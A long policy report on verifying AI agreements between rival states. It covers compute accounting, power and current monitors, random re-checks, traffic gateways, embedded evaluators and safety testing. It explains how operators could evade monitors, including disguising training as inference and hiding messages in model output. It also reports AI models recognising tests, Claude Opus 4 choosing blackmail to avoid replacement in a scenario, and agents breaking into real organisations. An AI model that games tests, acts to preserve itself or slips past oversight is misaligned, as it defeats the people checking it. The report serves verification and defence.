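A power meter outside the chips gives the verifier a separate measurement, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. It can miss work because operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on numerical precision. Even at a single known precision, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The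 verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could produce, so an operator whose declared work used little energy could run hidden work too and still produce an acceptable reading.

Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed either of these limits:

- energy: h(r₂ − r₁)/r₃ + b
- machine time: (1 − h)γ

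Here r₁ and r₂ are the least and most energy a declared operation can use, and r₃ is the least a hidden one can use. b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power, and γ is the speedup from running the hidden work at a lower precision. With the measured values, the limits are 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h). They meet at h = 0.42, where the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's full capacity at the declared precision. Unfortunately, 42% is close to what an ordinary training run achieves.

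This is a cautious upper limit, because no real job may be able to combine all the worst values. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose several other restrictions. The site with 100,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month at full speed, so if the 5.9% figure held there, the meter could still miss 1.5 × 10²⁵ of them. A power meter can therefore support the accounts but is a poor substitute for checking the declared work.

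An agreement can also make some kinds of work impractical, which leaves less to verify. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text requests send out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything else. Such a group could still run a model, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. A group working alone would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the speeds in their example. The limit wouldn't prevent small training jobs. Scher and Thiergart think it would require only minor changes to existing technology.

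### Checking a random sample

A verifier can't re-run a month of work by 100,000 chips, but it doesn't need to. If a share p of the records is false, the probability that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. This is enough whether the operator has a hundred thousand records or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

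The calculation assumes that the records cover everything the chips did. An operator that left a job out of the register would have no false record for the verifier to find. The verifier should therefore choose a random chip and a random minute, and ask for the record of what that chip was doing then.

The estimate of 300 checks also assumes that every false record fails the check and every honest one passes. If a check catches only half of the false records, the verifier needs 600 checks. If one honest record in 1,000 fails by accident, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

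Honest records could fail verification because of rounding. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them. Developers often treat these differences as random noise. A verifier who does the same has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide something. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether the differences are random. In repeated runs on unmodified software, models gave exactly the same results if the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines, used for compressed models, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

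An operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch size, which is how many requests each chip processed together. The batch size helps a verifier because an unreported extra request often changes the rounding in the calculations. But it made no difference when models were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

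Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts how an AI chip will round numbers. In a test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. A verifier could therefore check the work without owning the same AI chips. Cankaya's estimates imply that a verifier would need at least 30 server processors to check 3,200 typical requests a day, and at least 2,750 to check 32,000 very long ones.

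Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of records are false, assuming the verifier picks each request independently. But the cost estimate uses 50 batches of 64 requests. If an operator falsified whole batches, checking 50 batches would have only a 5% chance of finding a false one. The verifier should choose one request from each of 3,200 different batches. This seems possible, because the content of neighbouring requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests.

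The experiments covered only inference. Training more often uses routines that add numbers in the order they arrive, so results can vary between runs. Developers can replace these routines, and DeepSeek already prefers versions that give repeatable results.

### Checking work without revealing it

Re-running a job takes the model, the data and the code, which are the things a developer most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues both propose a small computing cluster that the two sides trust. The procedure would work roughly like this:

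1. As a job runs, the operator saves its inputs, outputs and settings. For training, it also saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals.
2. The operator gives the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short string calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can calculate the data from it.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching records to the trusted cluster. Both sides have examined this cluster and guard it together, and it has no connection to the outside.
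4. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes and repeats the work. For training, it starts from one snapshot, applies the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next snapshot.
5. Only the verdict leaves the cluster. Both sides then watch as the operator erases the records from it.

The operator can't rewrite its records once the verifier has the hashes, and the verifier never sees the model. The same machines could also run agreed safety tests on the model.

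The cluster could be small. Suppose the operator divides its month of work into a million records of 10²⁰ FLOP each, about four minutes' work for 1,000 chips. Repeating 300 of them would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, which 30 chips could perform in a month. The cluster would probably have to be bigger than that, because a frontier model may not fit on 30 chips and reproducing the results exactly may require the original arrangement of chips.

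Trust is a harder problem than size, because each side has to believe that the other hasn't tampered with the machines. Baker and colleagues count building such clusters as an unfinished task. Some AI chips can already encrypt their memory and sign a statement of which program they are running, a feature called confidential computing. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

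Another approach, from cryptography, is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed such a proof with little computation, so a valid proof may not show that the operator ran the model it claimed to run.

### Searching for undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* explains why larger sites are easier to find. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A smaller site can use the same cooling equipment as its neighbours.

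| Chips at the site | Power use | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 9 to 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The times assume the same chip speeds as the accounting example.

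An automated classifier, tested on a sample of known data centers, found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and it comes from open research, so intelligence agencies may do better. Data centers use power steadily day and night, so electricity records can help find them if local utilities cooperate. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to examine individually. A hidden site using 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

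These methods work less well against a state that is trying to hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Even 10,000 chips are enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centers would be, or established whether they could support frontier training.

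Tracking new chips makes the search for hidden sites easier over time. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a hidden site can use only chips from before the agreement, and these will gradually fail or become obsolete. The search therefore matters most at the start of the agreement, when the verifier also knows least.

### Six layers of evidence

A verifier needs several sources of evidence because an operator may find a way around any one of them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

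| Layer | What it can observe | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, model and data that a chip used | Both sides have to trust the chip's design and manufacture | Some features are common, but secure versions may need new chips |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | Traffic may not show everything a cluster did | Taps exist, but vetted devices and methods of analysis don't |
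| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical traces, compared with re-run work | Different work can leave similar traces | Experiments on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | A secret project may employ only loyal people | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | People may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Other parties can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

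Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But some of the layers share weaknesses. The taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, and a government that limits a secret project to a few loyal people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three human ones, all six would miss the violation 25% of the time.

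Verification that relies on people works best against large projects. If each person in a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, while a project with ten people has an 18% chance. Large hidden data centers need many builders, technicians and suppliers, but research teams may get smaller as AI systems do more of the work.

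### A gateway that fingerprints traffic

Network taps can also help show that an operator didn't invent its records later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway for all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The gateway hashes the data and sends only the hash to the verifier, who can later demand the matching records to check.

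Each side might suspect the other of rigging the gateway, so the design does not require any single processor that both sides trust. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light so that both sides receive a copy of the same signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the hashes are genuine. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.

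The hashes could still reveal the data if each covered too little of it. For example, if a hash covered a single word, a verifier could hash every possible word and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that each hash cover at least ten tokens, which would make guessing impractical.

On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would produce 1,260 petabytes of records a year, and the hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

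A more serious problem is that an operator could hide messages in the text that its models produce. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with the best existing checks, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Re-running inference exactly could prevent most of this leakage, so the gateway depends heavily on the success of Cankaya's other project.

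Guards and inspectors would also have to ensure that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Even then, the gateway would only make it harder to remove the results of secret work. A company that used a hidden model for research inside the same data center might need to send out very little.

### Recognising work from a chip's electric current

Training and inference produce different patterns in a chip's electric current, partly because training repeatedly updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of the current in an Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising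 training as inference. A strengthened version of the classifier, built without examples of the disguise being tested, caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own activity counters instead of an outside probe. They reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% against one method of disguising the training. An operator might also be able to falsify the counters, but it can't easily alter the verifier's own probe.

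Both classifiers learn to recognize forbidden work, so they may miss it in an unfamiliar disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead tested a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, including 188 complete episodes, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in which the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, although 47 began while an alarm was already on.

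It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was also idle for almost all of that time. Kimpson had only about half an hour of active inference for this test, which is too little to rule out six false alarms an hour on one busy chip. A verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before asking the operator to explain anything.

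An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. In the experiment, the alarm stayed on almost the whole time the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. This suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all work, but that rule would be very burdensome for a commercial data center that rents chips to thousands of customers.

The approach depends on accurate recordings of the declared work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. If the recordings leave out a declared activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the omission is easy to notice. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work that should set it off. The recordings also have to cover several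 days, because a monitor based on one day's recordings wrongly flagged 29% of the inference on other days.

### From one chip to a data center

Nobody has yet published a test of these methods across a working frontier data center. The gap between the experiments and that goal varies a lot:

| Method | Largest published test | What a data center would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-running of inference | Repeated runs of large models on several chips; software prediction of a small model | Software for frontier model designs and other makers' chips, and a version for training |
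| Traffic gateway | A software simulation at 39 megabits a second | A working device for links about 2,600 times as fast |
| Limit on hidden work from power use | One A100, using its own energy counter | Outside meters, and results for many chips at once |
| Recognition from electric current | One H200; Kimpson's monitor used a model with 168 million parameters | Frontier models, shared power supplies, and opponents who adapt |

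Kimpson and colleagues have also used simulated power data for a whole data center to detect training hidden in workloads declared as inference. Real data centers are likely to be messier, with faults, changing loads and many different jobs.

Two engineering projects work at the scale of server racks. Amodo, the firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running inference on a rack of H200s. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is good because developers are often poor judges of their own security. But Amodo is itself one of the developers, and its account gives no results for either project.

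### Can limits on AI be verified?

In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether pausing dangerous AI development would be wise, because China might not pause too. That would be a strong objection to any agreement if China's compliance were impossible to check, but the evidence supports a narrower objection, which depends on what the agreement limits and how much access the parties allow.

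A complete halt is one of the strictest limits, but at declared sites it would be the easiest to verify. Once the operator has switched off the chips, the verifier no longer has to distinguish one kind of work from another. Inspectors could start now, using cameras and power meters to confirm that the chips stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt.

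Rules that let the chips keep working are harder to verify. Enough inspectors could probably detect a large, months-long training run at a declared site even without new devices, because staff would know about it and the operator would have to account for the work of many thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But that access exposes secrets, and Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control shows why rivals may refuse it. The new devices matter mainly because they could provide the same assurance while revealing less.

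Those devices aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, although they think one kind of secure add-on processor could be designed and tested in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems they list include identifying what disguised code on a chip does, showing from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and detecting code or data designed to deceive a partial re-run. They also call for tamper-proof server enclosures and for independent experts to try to break the finished systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the experts who defined the most demanding level of AI auditing called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes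 short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

The sceptics are right that some limits will remain unverifiable for the foreseeable future. No method described here could reliably find a site with 100 chips, or show that nobody had improved a training algorithm on paper. Counting chips and operations also could not reveal whether a company was using permitted inference to automate its research. Verifying that would require evidence of the work's purpose, which is much more intrusive to collect than evidence of its quantity.

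## Verifying safety tests and safeguards

Even a perfect account of what a country's chips did would not show whether the resulting models were safe to use. In the example agreement between states A and B, A reported that a model had passed the agreed test in March. B will want to know whether the developer ran the test properly, who observed it, whether the model now in use is the one that passed, and whether its safeguards are still on. Even with good answers to these questions, B still has to decide how strongly a pass shows that the model is safe.

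### Who runs the test

A developer can run the agreed test and still make it easy to pass. A model's performance depends on the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts that testers give it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that can't find a software flaw in a single reply may find it after a day's work with the right tools. The agreement should therefore set a minimum testing effort, and it helps if the tester wants to find the danger.

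| Tester | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Complete | None, because their employer gains from a pass | Outsiders see only what the company publishes |
| An auditor the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the auditor wants more business from the company | The contract may bar publication of confidential findings |
| A government institute | Depends on the law or the company's consent | Independent of the company, but not of its own government | It can use classified knowledge of weapons, but may have to keep its results secret |
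| An embedded evaluator | Continuing, and close to an employee's | Better if the company doesn't pay, though it still chooses the evaluator | The company can remove some details from reports |

An outside reviewer can publicly disagree with a company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

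Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a weaker claim to independence because it is part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Congress placed a similar restriction on auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed, barring them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for the audit.

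A government institute doesn't depend on a company for its income, but a rival state may not trust the institute any more than it trusts the company. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a commentary by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that from China's perspective, evaluations built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Dong adds that Washington is not much reassured by a safety pledge that nobody outside has verified. Both complaints are reasonable, so B needs some part in the testing itself.

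In August 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each found some weaknesses in the other's models. A competitor has a good reason to search hard for flaws, but it may also exaggerate what it finds, so the two sides should agree on the scoring before testing begins.

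### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei regards this access as the step that would make any promise about the pace of AI verifiable. He cites banking as a precedent for it, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Under the proposal, companies in democratic countries would also coordinate on safety standards and limits on pace, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

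Such evaluators could notice things that a test report leaves out. If a borderline model has a 20% chance of passing a test on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A report on only the successful attempt would be accurate but misleading. An evaluator in the building could count the attempts and see whether staff had been using the model before it passed.

On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in negotiations over the terms of access, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

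Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Newer evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

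Redactions still leave readers having to trust the evaluator. In a study that began before the embedded programme, METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he argued that the missing details could have shown others how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold them from the public, but a rival state would then have to trust an American organisation's judgement without seeing its evidence.

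OpenAI's agreements of November 16 are narrower. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though this kind of checking was central to Amodei's proposal.

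Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This term would be worth copying in a treaty because it lets readers know where evidence is missing.

### What Chinese regulators may inspect

China has given its regulators legal powers that no voluntary evaluator has. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can examine an AI service's training data, how people labelled it, and the algorithms behind the service. Some services also need a security assessment before launch. The company doesn't choose its inspector and can't end the arrangement.

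These powers apply mainly when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service either. The rules also don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role during a model's development. A Chinese standards committee asks developers to check safety during training and warns of models that deceive their evaluators, but it does so in a framework that is only guidance.

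Embedded evaluators at American companies may thus see more of a model's development, while Chinese regulators have firmer authority over what reaches the public. If an agreement only required each country to apply its existing system, the United States would have to rely on Chinese officials' word about internal models, and China would have to rely on evaluators whom American companies had chosen. Amodei has since moved towards binding rules. The Decoder reports that in June he called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. His principles for legislation, published in November, include embedded evaluators.

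### The model in use and its safeguards

Testers often switch off some safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that certain outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure what a model is capable of. The results matter if someone steals the model or finds a way around its filters, but they don't show how the public product behaves. The agreement should therefore require one test with lowered safeguards and another with the public product's safeguards, and specify which result counts.

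A filter that does very well in a test may still fail against a persistent user. Suppose a model without its filter would give useful help with 80% of dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 99% of that help. Only 0.8% of requests then succeed, but someone who makes 100 attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The company can reduce that chance by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but a test of single requests would not measure this benefit.

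B also needs to know that the company deployed the model that passed. The company could give the verifier a hash of the tested weights. The hash should also cover the filters, the standing instructions and the list of tools the model may use, since changing any of these could make the model far more dangerous even if the weights stayed the same.

Even when the hash of a model file matches, a different model may be answering customers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for customers who rent AI models from cloud companies. Like the proposals for a trusted cluster, its method relies on hashed records and random re-checks, but a protected area of the cloud company's own processor repeats the work, one small piece of the model at a time. If the company had substituted another model, the results wouldn't match. Cryptographic proofs could in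 principle replace the repeated work, but one such system cited in the paper takes up to 15 extra minutes to produce a single token from a fairly small model.

A state might be able to break into the protected processor. Updates are also a practical problem, because a developer that modifies its model every week would need a new hash each time, and repeating the whole test for every change could make small repairs very slow. The parties could allow a shorter test for minor updates, provided the developer repeats the full test after a fixed number of them. Otherwise, many small changes could add up to an untested model.

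### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold some diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software identified a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It kept the pollution controls fully on during tests and weakened them on the road.

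Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly between Los Angeles and Seattle. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

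| Car | Laboratory result | Emissions on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 times as high |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 times as high |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit | Generally at or below it, except on a hilly route |

The BMW's results made it hard to blame the equipment, or to argue that no diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving. But the measurements didn't show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen didn't admit the deception until September 2015, 16 months after the study, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. About 482,000 cars in the United States, and around 11 million worldwide,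 had the software used to cheat.

The researchers succeeded because anyone could obtain the car and measure its exhaust without help from Volkswagen. Outsiders can test a public AI model in a similar way by opening ordinary accounts and mixing test requests with everyday ones, but they can't do this with a model that the company keeps internal.

### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was being tested. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an honest developer may have a model that does this and not know.

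In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an attempt to train models not to misbehave covertly, for example by deliberately hiding information from the people they work for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

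Another experiment shows how large the difference can be. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. According to Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, the model thought it was in a test 65% of the time. Together, these figures imply an overall blackmail rate of about 24%, less than half the rate when the model took the situation to be real. The scenario was deliberately extreme, and what a model writes about its beliefs may be inaccurate, so these figures are not forecasts of ordinary behaviour.

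Scale, which supplies data and tests for AI, ran a similar scenario. It changed the names, added dull work emails and made the incriminating ones subtler until the model no longer mentioned a test in its reasoning. More realistic tests help, though the model may still have suspected a test without mentioning it. The problem continued in 2026, when testers reported that GPT-6 Astra had begun to recognise their tests. Anthropic now expects evaluators to be able to tell when a model only pretends to be aligned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

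A simple calculation shows what recognition does to the value of a pass. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is below about 3/n. Suppose that it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only n(1 − r) tests are then informative, and the limit on its behaviour in ordinary use becomes

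3 / (n(1 − r))

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure and recognises none of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to 1%, so a model that performs a million tasks a day could fail 10,000 times a day. If it recognises every test, the results don't measure its ordinary behaviour at all. Nobody can reliably measure what share of tests a model recognises, so a verifier should treat a pass as permission to begin a closely watched deployment.

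### Records, incident reports and whistleblowers

Records of actual use could show whether an AI model behaves differently in use than in safety tests, just as the drive to Seattle showed that the Passat polluted more on the road than in the lab. Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. The company adds to each entry a hash of the previous one, and regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider. If the company later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Inspectors could compare a random sample of these records with the test results and ask about large differences. The method can't reveal events that the company never recorded, and inspectors would have to remove customers' personal details.

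How quickly an incident is reported depends on how quickly the company discovers it, because the deadlines in California's and New York's laws start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York gives 72 hours.

Two cases from 2026 show how long companies can take to discover incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If an agreement had required notice to other governments within 24 hours of discovery, OpenAI could have complied by telling them on July 21, eight days after the attack ended. Anthropic took longer. On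 July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty evaluations, which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. An agreement should therefore also set a deadline for finding incidents, for example by requiring companies to review the records of their most capable agents every day.

Employees may know about an incident before any outsider does, but they need to feel able to report it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. That fear makes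 embedded evaluators less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent evaluations and protection from retaliation. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people in their company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients. The risk is much greater between rival states, because an employee who gives technical information to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for espionage. A treaty would need to name a body that staff may lawfully report to, and both countries would have to change their laws to match.

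### What two rival states could check today

The two countries don't start from equal positions. American testers can download many leading Chinese models and examine them without asking anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and don't offer them in China, so Chinese testers would need agreed access even to the public versions. With such access, this is roughly how far each side could get without new technology:

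| Claim | What the other state could check | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the agreed test | Its observers could watch, using questions that both sides had sealed beforehand | That the developer hadn't trained the model to pass, or practised until it did |
| The public product has working safeguards | Its testers could use the product through ordinary accounts | That selected customers don't get a version with fewer safeguards |
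| The model in use is the one that passed | It could compare the answers of both models to the same questions | That there are no small or well-hidden changes |
| The company tests models before using them internally | Very little | The company, its government and any embedded evaluators |
| The company reports serious incidents | It could look for incidents with victims outside the company | That the company reports the rest |
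| A model that passes will behave well in use | It could watch public behaviour over time | The test, which even the developer can't fully validate |

The fourth claim is the most important gap, because a company is likely to use its most capable models internally first. Embedded evaluators could close part of the gap, but an evaluator whom B trusts is probably one whom A doesn't want near its models. A compromise might be a mixed team, including people from third countries, that has full access inside the company but can report only whether the company has kept a few agreed rules. Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore decide together what to test and what evidence to require. They could start with public models, where neither side has to reveal its weights, and see whether they reach the same verdict on the same model.

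## Responding to suspected violations

Verifiers will sometimes accuse parties that have done nothing wrong. Suppose that a treaty covers 1,000 data centers, that 2% of them violate it in a given period, and that the verification system flags 90% of the violators and 5% of the compliant data centers. The system would flag 18 of the 20 violators, but also 49 of the 980 compliant data centers. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, would be real.

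A second check that is equally accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, confirms about 16 of the 18 real alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones. About 87% of the confirmed alarms are then real, although the two checks together catch 81% of cheats instead of 90%. But if half of the false alarms come from a fault that causes false alarms in both checks, only 39% of the confirmed alarms are real. A power reading combined with a whistleblower's report is therefore better evidence than readings from two similar meters.

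The figures also depend on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. A government that believes 20% of parties cheat will conclude that 82% of first alarms are real. A more optimistic government will arrive at a lower figure, so the two can disagree in good faith about the same alarm. After two independent checks their estimates are much closer, at 87% for the optimist and 99% for the pessimist.

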